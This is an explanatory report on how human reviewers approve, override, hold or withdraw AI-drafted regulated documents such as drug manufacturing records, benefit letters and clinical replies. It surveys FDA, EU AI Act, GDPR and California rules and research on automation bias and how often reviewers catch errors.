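# Human override and stop controls for AI-drafted regulated documents

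## What does it mean to override or stop an AI-drafted document?

AI systems now write first drafts of documents that carry legal weight, such as drug manufacturing records, clinical notes, court filings and decisions on benefits or insurance claims. These documents are regulated, meaning that a law or a regulator's rules govern what goes into them, who approves them or how long an organisation must keep them. Usually a human reviewer has to check the draft before anyone relies on it, and has authority to approve, change or refuse it. Overriding an AI-drafted document means rejecting, changing or reversing one output of the system. Stopping means halting the system itself, or holding back a whole group of its drafts, and leaving the work in a safe state. An arrangement in which no output has any effect until a person has acted on it is usually called human-in-the-loop.

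Reviewing AI output is a new job for many professionals. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing what an AI system proposes, such as a diagnosis or a message to a patient. Drug makers are moving in the same direction. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* lists drafting operating procedures and helping to investigate deviations (departures from a set procedure) among current uses of AI. A reviewer can sign a finished draft without opening the sources that a writer would have had to read.

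FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, cites a small company in Livonia, Michigan, for failing to review the drug specifications, procedures and master production records it had created with AI agents. The firm had also sold drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. It told inspectors that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. The letter lists other violations, including insects in the building and drugs sold without microbiological testing, so careful review of the AI drafts alone would not have brought the firm into compliance.

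### The path of one document

A master production record contains the recipe and instructions for making a drug. *Master production and control records*, a section of the eCFR (the online text of US federal regulations), lists the contents: the product's name and strength, the weight of every component, the expected yield and its limits, the packaging and labels, and full instructions for manufacture, sampling and testing. A firm needs a separate record for each batch size. For example, a hypothetical firm that makes a 50 mg tablet in batches of 100,000 wants to move to batches of 200,000 and asks an AI system to draft the new record.

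(Europe may not allow this. As Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* explains, a draft annex to the EU's manufacturing guidelines would keep large language models out of work that directly affects patient safety or product quality. The European Medicines Agency is still weighing responses that favoured allowing them, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*.)

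The work starts with the old master record, the development report, and the specification for each ingredient. A reviewer who gets involved this early can check that the system has the current version of each source. Skipping this check is easy but hard to make up for later, because a draft based on an outdated report looks just like one based on the current report.

The system then writes the draft. It calculates that 200,000 tablets at 50 mg each need 10 kg of active ingredient, and fills in the other weights, the mixing times and the drying temperature. The draft has no force yet, so a reviewer who throws it away, corrects a line or asks for another loses only time.

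At the review stage, the federal rule requires one person to prepare, date and sign the record and a second person to check it independently and sign it too. The firm's quality control unit must also approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*). When AI drafts the record, the person who signs as preparer may have written none of the text, in which case both signers are reviewing the same machine-written draft. A review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that undue trust in automated aids affects teams as well as individuals, so the second check may be less independent than the rule is meant to ensure.

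Once the signatures and the quality unit's approval are in place, the record takes effect. That is its release. (Drug makers also speak of releasing a batch of tablets for sale, which is a later and separate decision.)

Once the factory starts using the master record, every batch gets its own record. The eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978) requires that record to include an accurate reproduction of the master, which someone checks, dates and signs. This check only compares the copy with the master, so if the master has the wrong drying temperature, every copy will have it too and still pass. Before the tablets go on sale, the quality unit reviews the batch's paperwork against the firm's approved written procedures, as the eCFR's *Production record review* requires, but the faulty master is part of that standard too. The unit can still refuse the batch. It must also investigate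 any unexplained discrepancy, even after the tablets have shipped, and extend the investigation to other batches that may share the fault.

### Four powers

What a reviewer can usefully do about an error depends on how far the error has travelled.

Rejecting or changing a single draft is an override in the strict sense, and it fixes only that document. If the reviewer corrects the drying temperature and signs, the system that produced the error keeps running, and the next draft may contain the same mistake.

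A reviewer who finds an error in one document may need to hold the whole batch. If one run of the system produced records for twelve products and one record has a wrong temperature, the reviewer has good reason to keep the other eleven from taking effect until someone has checked them. In a drug plant, the hold can cover the products as well as their records, since the quality unit has authority to reject drug products and can keep tablets in the warehouse while it resolves the problem with their record.

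Halting the system prevents new drafts but does not affect drafts already waiting for a signature or records already in use. While the system is halted, the documents still have to be written, typically by people. A reviewer with full authority over single drafts may have no authority to halt the system.

Withdrawing a released document is the hardest of the four, because other people have acted on it. The firm can pull a master record from use in an afternoon, but dealing with the tablets made from it is harder. The FDA has separate terms for this, set out in the eCFR's *General Provisions* (1978). Taking the tablets back is a stock recovery if they are still under the firm's direct control and none of the lot has gone out for sale or use. Removing or correcting them is a recall if they are on the market and break the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. A correction,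 such as relabelling, can leave the product where it is.

The Michigan case shows why a halt does not replace a withdrawal. The company had already stopped making drugs when the letter arrived, but FDA still asked how it would verify the products that remained on the market within their expiry dates. FDA also asked it to confirm that it would act quickly if evidence of poor quality emerged, for example by notifying customers or recalling products.

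### How a signature turns a draft into a decision

A draft binds nobody until someone signs it. The eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) treats an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten one. The signed record must show who signed, when, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Firms must have written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures, and controls that make it hard for a signer to disown the record later. A full audit trail is a time-stamped record of who or what created, changed, approved or rejected each version. The regulation requires a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete a record.

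None of this shows that the signer read the document. Under the same regulation, a person who signs a series of records in one sitting must enter full credentials for the first but only a single component, such as a password, for the rest. Someone could therefore approve forty drafts in a row by entering little more than a password for each, without reading them.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some researchers call this quasi-automation. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they had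 heavy workloads and little guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

European data protection guidance similarly treats a decision as solely automated if the human involvement is only token. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, calculates in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a reviewer who must oversee 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day has to get through about 21 pages a minute. Even a competent and fully authorised person can't review reports at that speed.

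A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping drafts. If 4 of 200 drafts contain a serious error, a perfect reviewer approves 196 of them, or 98%, while a reviewer who reads nothing approves all 200. The two rates differ by only two percentage points, and if none of the drafts contains a serious error, they are identical. The important question is whether the reviewer would refuse a bad draft, and the direct way to find out is to give them a draft with a known error planted in it, called a seeded error.

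### Why reviewers miss things, and what they miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. In the tablet example, a reviewer who sees 50 °C in the development report and 60 °C in the draft, and assumes the system must have had a newer figure, is showing automation bias. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that is usually reliable, as when a reviewer who has seen forty clean drafts signs the forty-first without opening the report. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping, with attention at the root of both. It reports that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice did not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

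*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment that shows the pattern. The 80 students in it did simulated flight tasks that included watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events but failed to do so for 6 events out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, but it did worse when the aid failed. Because these were students doing simulated flight tasks, how often reviewers catch errors in AI-written text has to be measured separately.

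Skitka used "omission" for a person missing a problem that the aid also missed, and "commission" for a person following the aid when it is wrong. Here the terms apply to the text instead, which is more convenient for documents.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the tablet record |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | Something wrong that is present in the text | The draft gives a drying temperature of 60 °C; the development report gives 50 °C |
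| Error of omission | Something that should be in the text and is missing | There is no instruction to sample the powder blend before pressing the tablets |
| Visible failure | A fault that shows at once | The column of ingredient weights is empty |
| Silent error | An error that raises no alarm and leaves the document looking normal | The minimum yield reads 85% when it should read 95% |
| Late error | An error that someone finds only after release | Tablets degrade early in storage tests, and months later the firm traces this to the drying temperature |

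The labels overlap. The wrong drying temperature is a silent error of commission, and it becomes a late error if nobody notices it before release. Any error still in the document after review is an escaped error.

The yield limits exist to trigger an investigation when a batch comes out too small or too large. With the minimum mistakenly set at 85%, a batch that yields 88% goes through without one, so the error also disables a later check. With an omission, the reviewer has no wrong line to look at. Only someone who already knew that process validation was required could have spotted that the Michigan firm's was missing.

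Even a careful reader can't catch some silent errors. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online column, advised a drug company whose AI tool proposed a risk rating for each manufacturing deviation. The quality team approved the ratings one at a time. It could have overridden any of them, but each looked reasonable, so nobody had a reason to. The company didn't notice that one site never got a rating above medium until it compared several months of results by site. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, so the words the tool associated with high risk rarely came up. Some of those deviations should have been rated high.

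Three questions remain about the reviewer's power. The first is what a law or an organisation must require to make that power real. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes the acting head of the FDA's drug centre as saying that an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output before anyone acts on it. It also raises the question of how much review that takes, which the agency has not specified. The second is what helps reviewers catch errors, since telling them to be careful does little. The third is what has to change when an error is hidden, or is found only after the document is in use.

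## What do laws and regulators require of the reviewer?

The rules on AI-drafted documents differ on who must review a draft, when, and what record the reviewer must leave. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, is the most explicit about overriding and stopping a system, but the relevant parts do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The FDA's main manufacturing rules date from 1978 and do not mention AI, yet the agency has already used them against a company that relied on AI drafts.

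### Five abilities under the AI Act

The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a drafting tool to a benefits office, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. Article 14 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

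The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
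- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Suppose a benefits officer opens a draft letter refusing a housing allowance because the applicant earns too much. Under (a), she should know whether the tool tends to misread irregular income from self-employment. Under (c), she needs to be able to tell whether the income figure in the letter comes from a tax return or is the tool's estimate. Ability (d) lets her discard the letter, and the word "reverse" suggests she could also undo a refusal sent last week. If the same mistake appears in a whole morning's letters, someone needs ability (e). That person may not be the officer, because Article 14 does not clearly require one person to hold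 all five abilities. The Act also does not define a safe state for a drafting tool with letters still in the queue.

An inspector can check (d) and (e) fairly easily by asking to see the reject and stop buttons work. Ability (b) is harder to check because it concerns a state of mind. It may also achieve little if the provider meets it with an on-screen warning, because in experiments neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Article 14 is also about what the design makes possible, so a tool could comply even if nobody ever pressed its reject button.

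The Act prescribes a particular way of checking only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, not for document review. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration and border work if they consider two checks disproportionate.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This goes further than Article 14 because it concerns the reviewer's actual position in the organisation. For example, the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged or banned overrides had software that let them change the category. An office that ran a high-risk system that way could break Article 26(2) even if the product were compliant,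 because its reviewers would lack authority.

Article 26(2) comes closest to addressing the reviewer's workload when it requires "support". That would seem to include enough time to read the file, but the Act does not mention time. Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, if it controls them, for at least six months. Those logs may show when an officer clicked "approve", but Article 26 does not require the officer to record why.

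The Act's general duty on staff training has become softer. Since February 2025 it had required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. According to the law firm Cooley, the July 2026 amendments reworded this so that the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" such training. Article 26(2) sets a stricter training requirement, but only for high-risk systems.

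### Which drafting tools count as high-risk

A system can enter the high-risk category either through product law, for example as part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, or through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) goes through them one by one.

That list covers only some regulated documents. It includes decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a tool that drafts refusals of private insurance claims is not clearly covered. The justice entry covers tools that help judicial authorities apply the law, which would include a system that drafts judgments for a court but probably not one that drafts briefs for a lawyer. Drug manufacturing records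 and clinical notes are not on the list, though a tool that writes clinical notes could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment.

Adding a human reviewer does not remove a tool from the Act's high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, which human review does not change. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by writing "a human must approve every letter" in the manual. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense to exempt a system because its provider promises that oversight.

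Article 6(3) does let a provider exempt a system on the list if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing visa documents in fixed folders or flagging incomplete forms.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It compares finished decisions with past patterns, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
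- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The Commission reads the last description narrowly, though a company selling a drafting tool might well choose it, since a draft comes before a decision. The Commission's example of a preparatory tool is one that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. The tool supplies general information and does not evaluate the case. According to the Commission, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays a decisive role in the decision and does not qualify. A draft letter containing the words "your application is refused" looks like a specific recommendation, even if an officer has to sign it.

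It is harder to tell whether summarising tools are exempt. A tool that condenses a 60-page application into one page makes no recommendation, and the Act's examples of preparatory work include "processing" files. But the officer may never look at the full application, and a summary that leaves out a disability has a large effect on the outcome. The Commission refuses the procedural exemption to tools that label material as useful or less useful for the human assessment. Leaving a page out of a summary involves much the same judgement, so a cautious provider would not count on an exemption.

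The order of work also matters. A tool may qualify as improving finished human work if an officer writes a decision and AI then makes it clearer, provided that the changes do not affect anyone's rights or legal or economic position. The tool does not qualify under that heading when AI writes the decision and the officer clarifies it, even if the resulting letter is identical.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation or reliability. A tool that judges whether an applicant's finances justify a benefit would probably meet that definition. Splitting the tool into separate modules that extract facts, score them and write the letter doesn't change its classification, because the Commission treats the combination as one system.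 It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked steps.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. The Commission had proposed letting them exempt themselves without registering the system in the EU's public database, but Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council refused and settled on a simplified registration. Someone who suspects that a provider has wrongly exempted its system will at least be able to find the system in the database.

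These readings are provisional. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, says the final version is planned for the end of the year, and the November bulletin from the law firm Arnold & Porter, *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), still described the guidelines as a draft. Even the final version will not be binding. The part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), makes clear that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the natural place to explain what Article 14 requires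 in practice.

### When the AI Act's requirements start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished, so companies should not count on another delay.

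Systems that reach the market before the relevant date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs a drafting tool in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies. Whether updates count as a significant design change will matter a great deal for tools built on language models, because their makers replace the underlying model every few months.

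One rule in the Act already gives legal weight to human review. Since August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* lists human review among the grounds for an exception. The rule seldom affects regulated documents, because most of them go to one person or stay in a company's files.

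### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The AI Act's rules do not apply yet, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

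A reviewer can therefore step in before or after the letter goes out. If an officer really decides each case beforehand, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the system decides alone under one of the exceptions, a human might not review the case until someone complains about the letter. The person harmed by an error then has to find it, and may not know that the letter contains one.

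The difficult question is whether an officer "really decides". The Court of Justice dealt with a version of it in case C-634/21 (7 December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how the score worked. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

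The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its method, and the bank would be unable to explain it because the bank did not know the method.

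An AI draft is like the SCHUFA score in that someone else formally makes the decision. If officers sign nearly every refusal as written, a claimant could argue that the office draws strongly on its drafts. The office could reasonably reply that two organisations divided the work in SCHUFA, whereas an office that uses its own tool is responsible for the whole process and cannot shift blame to a supplier in the same way. It could also reply that a high rate of agreement may only mean that the drafts are good. A court would learn more from how the officers work: whether they open the applicant's file, how many letters they handle in an hour, and whether anyone has got into trouble for refusing a draft. Data protection authorities ask similar questions when they look for token involvement, and the EDPS has a checklist for this.

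Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about individuals. A wrong drying temperature in a master production record can harm thousands of patients, but Article 22 does not apply because setting the temperature is not a decision about any individual patient.

### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA's letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab contains the most direct statement of what a reviewer of drug records must do. Purolea, a Michigan firm, did not review its AI-written specifications, procedures and master production records. It made homeopathic drugs, including products labeled as relieving shingles and genital herpes, which the FDA considers unapproved new drugs. When FDA inspectors visited its plant from 28 to 30 October 2025, the owner told them that the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations.

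The letter, dated 2 April 2026, gives the missing process validation as an example of overreliance on AI. The owner had explained that she did not know of the requirement because the agent's output never included it.

The FDA put these findings under their own heading, "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing", but based them on two existing rules in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 211.22(c) requires the quality control unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications, so failing to review the AI-generated documents violated it. Section 211.100 requires written procedures for production and process control that are designed to ensure the drug has the qualities it is supposed to have. The FDA cited this section for the missing validation.

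Under the letter, a firm that uses AI to create documents must review them to ensure that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. Read literally, that is a very high standard, because any missed error would mean that the review had failed to ensure accuracy. But the company in this case had a quality unit that had not even made sure that someone reviewed batch records before the drugs shipped. The case makes it clear that failing to review at all is a violation. It is much less informative about how the FDA would treat a firm whose qualified reviewer spent an hour on a record and missed one wrong figure.

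If the company makes drugs again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This is wider than the duty to review documents. It would cover, for example, a chat window answer to an employee who asked whether a batch needed another test.

It might not have caught the missing validation, though, because the agent had written nothing about validation for anyone to clear. When something is omitted, the reviewer's training matters at least as much as the clearance. Section 211.25 of the US rules separately requires people in drug manufacturing to have the education, training and experience for the functions they perform. The FDA also recommended that the firm hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation before trying to resolve its compliance status.

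A warning letter binds only the firm that receives it, and only in a loose sense. Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, has since repeated the point more generally, in remarks that the National Law Review quoted. He demanded that an "expert" clear AI output before anyone acts on it, which amounts to a human-in-the-loop rule. This goes further than the letter, which only required clearance by an authorised representative. Davis called AI a legitimate aid in creating documents, but said that using it as a substitute for expert judgement will count as a violation.

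The *National Law Review* article also asks whether a more reliable tool would need less review. It predicts that until the FDA answers, quality staff will be reluctant to reduce review because they may be held responsible for any violation. That seems right for a well-run company, but less so for one like Purolea, which did not have much of a quality unit.

### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing

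European regulators instead began by asking which AI models drug makers should use at all. In July 2025 they published a six-page draft annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). EMA's inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, so it could influence practice well beyond the EU.

For "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes large language models and other generative AI because they do not meet those conditions. Manufacturers may use them in non-critical applications if qualified and trained staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

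It is not entirely clear whether using AI to draft a master production record counts as critical. A manufacturer could argue that the draft has no direct impact, because two people sign the record and the quality unit approves it before the factory uses it. An inspector could answer that the record determines what goes into the tablets, and that if human approval were enough to make an impact indirect, almost no use of AI would be critical. The inspector's argument seems stronger the more errors reviewers miss.

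Two clauses deal with the reviewer when a model gives input to a human decision and the manufacturer has reduced its testing of the model. Clause 3.3 requires the description of the model's intended use to include the operator's responsibility, and requires the manufacturer to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires the manufacturer to keep records of the process. A person may also have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the work is and how well the model has been tested.

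Sachin Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this a trade in which a company can test its model less if it makes the reviewer a documented and monitored part of the process. He thinks the reviewer's part is harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, reads the clauses similarly and argues that they already contain the answer for generative AI. A manufacturer usually cannot inspect a language model's training data or prevent the supplier from changing the model, so more of the assurance has to come from a qualified person.

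Drapeau acknowledges a problem with relying on the reviewer in this way. The reviewer sees a finished text, often with no reliable sign of how the model arrived at it, and a wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a right one. The clauses also address models that the draft permits, such as a classifier that accepts or rejects tablets. Someone checking a 40-page record has to find the evidence, whereas a picture of a chipped tablet shows it directly. For generative AI in non-critical work, the draft only suggests that manufacturers may consider the annex's principles where they apply.

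Drug makers objected to the exclusion. ISPE, an industry association for pharmaceutical engineering, asked regulators to set out what they expect of such models instead of excluding them. EMA's notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026) record about 1,300 public comments on the draft and a request to allow language models in critical work under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators had no position on the request at that point.

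Regulators have since been looking for evidence. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July at which AI experts discussed guardrails, meaning technical controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. The agency asked them how much human oversight manufacturers would still need with guardrails in place, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy. It also asked whether any critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. Excluding AI from those decisions alone would be a plausible compromise, but EMA has not announced one.

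Annex 22 was still a consultation draft when Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. The exclusion of generative AI is therefore still a proposal, and manufacturers planning for 2027 do not know whether the final text will include it.

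### A decision that California reserves for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues of the case, may make that determination.

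The AI Act requires that a person be able to override the system. SB 1120, by contrast, gives the software's output no standing as a decision, so an insurer can't defend a denial by pointing out that a doctor could have stepped in.

The law is also unusually specific about the clinician's review. The clinician must review and consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who reads only the AI's draft denial has not done that, even if the draft is right. A signature alone doesn't prove that the doctor reviewed the required information. Regulators can inspect the tool under the law, and they could compare the time of each signature with the record of which files the doctor opened, if the insurer keeps one.

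SB 1120 has a limited reach. It does not cover benefits that large employers fund themselves, because federal law keeps state insurance rules away from those plans. And it concerns medical necessity, so a denial because the policy excludes a treatment altogether raises different questions. (California has a separate law on police reports drafted with AI.)

### Review time and catch rates

None of these rules sets a minimum time for reviewing a document or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. California limits how long insurers can take to decide on treatment, which protects patients from waiting but may put more pressure on the clinician.

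Draft Annex 22 comes closest to requiring a catch rate. It requires manufacturers to monitor whether a reviewer performs consistently, so they need some way to measure performance. Clause 4.3 also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well its people did the job before. Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured this. He proposes testing whether a reviewer can spot particular faults, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The reviewer would then be qualified for one system, one version and one task, and would need reassessment when any of these changed. The draft itself sets no pass mark.

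Regulators have a reason not to set minimum review times. EMA told drug companies in February that very detailed rules on AI may not be feasible because so much depends on context. Ten minutes might be more than enough to review a two-paragraph letter but far too short for a master production record. A fixed minimum could also become the normal review time, with reviewers leaving the document open until the system lets them approve it.

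That argument is weaker for catch rates, because a regulator could require each organisation to measure how many seeded errors its reviewers find and to set its own threshold according to the harm a missed error would do. Currently, an organisation can give its reviewers every power in the table without ever finding out whether they would notice a bad draft.

| Rule | Who may refuse | At what point | Record required | In force? |
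|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People to whom the deployer assigns oversight | While the system is in use; they can also reverse an output | Automatic system logs, for at least six months | No. From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real power over the decision | Before the decision, or afterwards at the affected person's request | No specific review record, but the organisation must be able to show that it complies | Yes, since May 2018 |
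| US drug manufacturing rules, as FDA applied them to Purolea | The firm's quality control unit | Before anyone acts on the AI output | For a master production record, dated signatures of the preparer and an independent checker | Yes |
| Draft EU GMP Annex 22 | A qualified operator | Before use of the output, under the firm's own procedure | Records of human review where the firm has reduced its testing of the model | No. Still a draft on 4 November 2026 |
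| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Before a denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | Written clinical reasons for the decision, with the name of the responsible professional for the treating provider | Yes, since January 2025 |

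## How often do reviewers catch errors in AI drafts?

In one of the most direct tests, doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients caught only about a third of the errors. Reviewers did much better in some other studies. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and from short texts, so it is only a rough guide to how well someone would review a 40-page manufacturing record.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

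Joshua Biro, a researcher at the US hospital group MedStar Health, and his colleagues published the test in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors, which Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, list and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes in more detail:

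- a typing error in the name of a medication;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug and did not raise diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only one caught all four.

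Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty reply without edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per reply must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An audit trail would show those physicians as active reviewers, so a recorded edit is not evidence that the reviewer found the error.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful and 90% called them trustworthy, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 70% called them accurate. These opinions had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts had nothing seriously wrong with them. But 75% also considered the drafts safe to use, although 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one error to a simulated patient. An organisation will not learn much about how many errors get through by asking its reviewers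 whether the drafts are safe.

### Omissions and false statements

The ketoacidosis reply is the clearest omission of the four, and five physicians caught it. Physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors overall, so around seven caught each of the others on average. They caught the omission slightly less often, but the gap is two physicians on a single message and could easily be chance. The blood clot reply is also hard to classify because it could be either a false statement about urgency or a missing warning.

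It is perhaps more surprising that so many physicians missed the typing error. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* describes a consistent finding that people detect spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, which they can notice only by connecting several words or sentences. A misspelled drug name should therefore have been the easiest of the four errors to catch. The physicians may have missed it because they were reading for whether the advice sounded right.

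Omissions are still likely to be harder to catch, since they leave no wrong line to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, concludes that the only way to find a missing precedent is to redo the research, so reviewing the output can't be enough even in principle. That seems slightly too strong. Five physicians did notice the missing ketoacidosis warning, with the patient's message in front of them, and an experienced lawyer might notice that a brief leaves out a famous case. The argument works best for omissions that neither the source material nor the reviewer's own knowledge brings to mind.

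Omissions also matter because AI drafts contain so many of them. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* tested two products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, of which 88 were omissions. With that mix, a reviewer who caught every false statement and no omissions would leave more than two-thirds of the errors in place. (AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too: in a test by Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the seven planted errors out of 100 that no system caught were all omissions.)

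### What the physician study leaves open

The sample was small, with twenty physicians from one hospital system. Each error appeared in only one message, so the study can't separate the effect of the type of error from the effect of the message itself. The setting was also simulated, and physicians might take more care with a real child, or less at the end of a long day. Biro and Ratwani note that a primary care physician gets almost 50 electronic messages a day.

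The study's most important gap is that no group of physicians wrote replies without AI. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. The study shows that errors get past reviewers, but not that the draft caused the miss or that physicians working alone would write safer replies.

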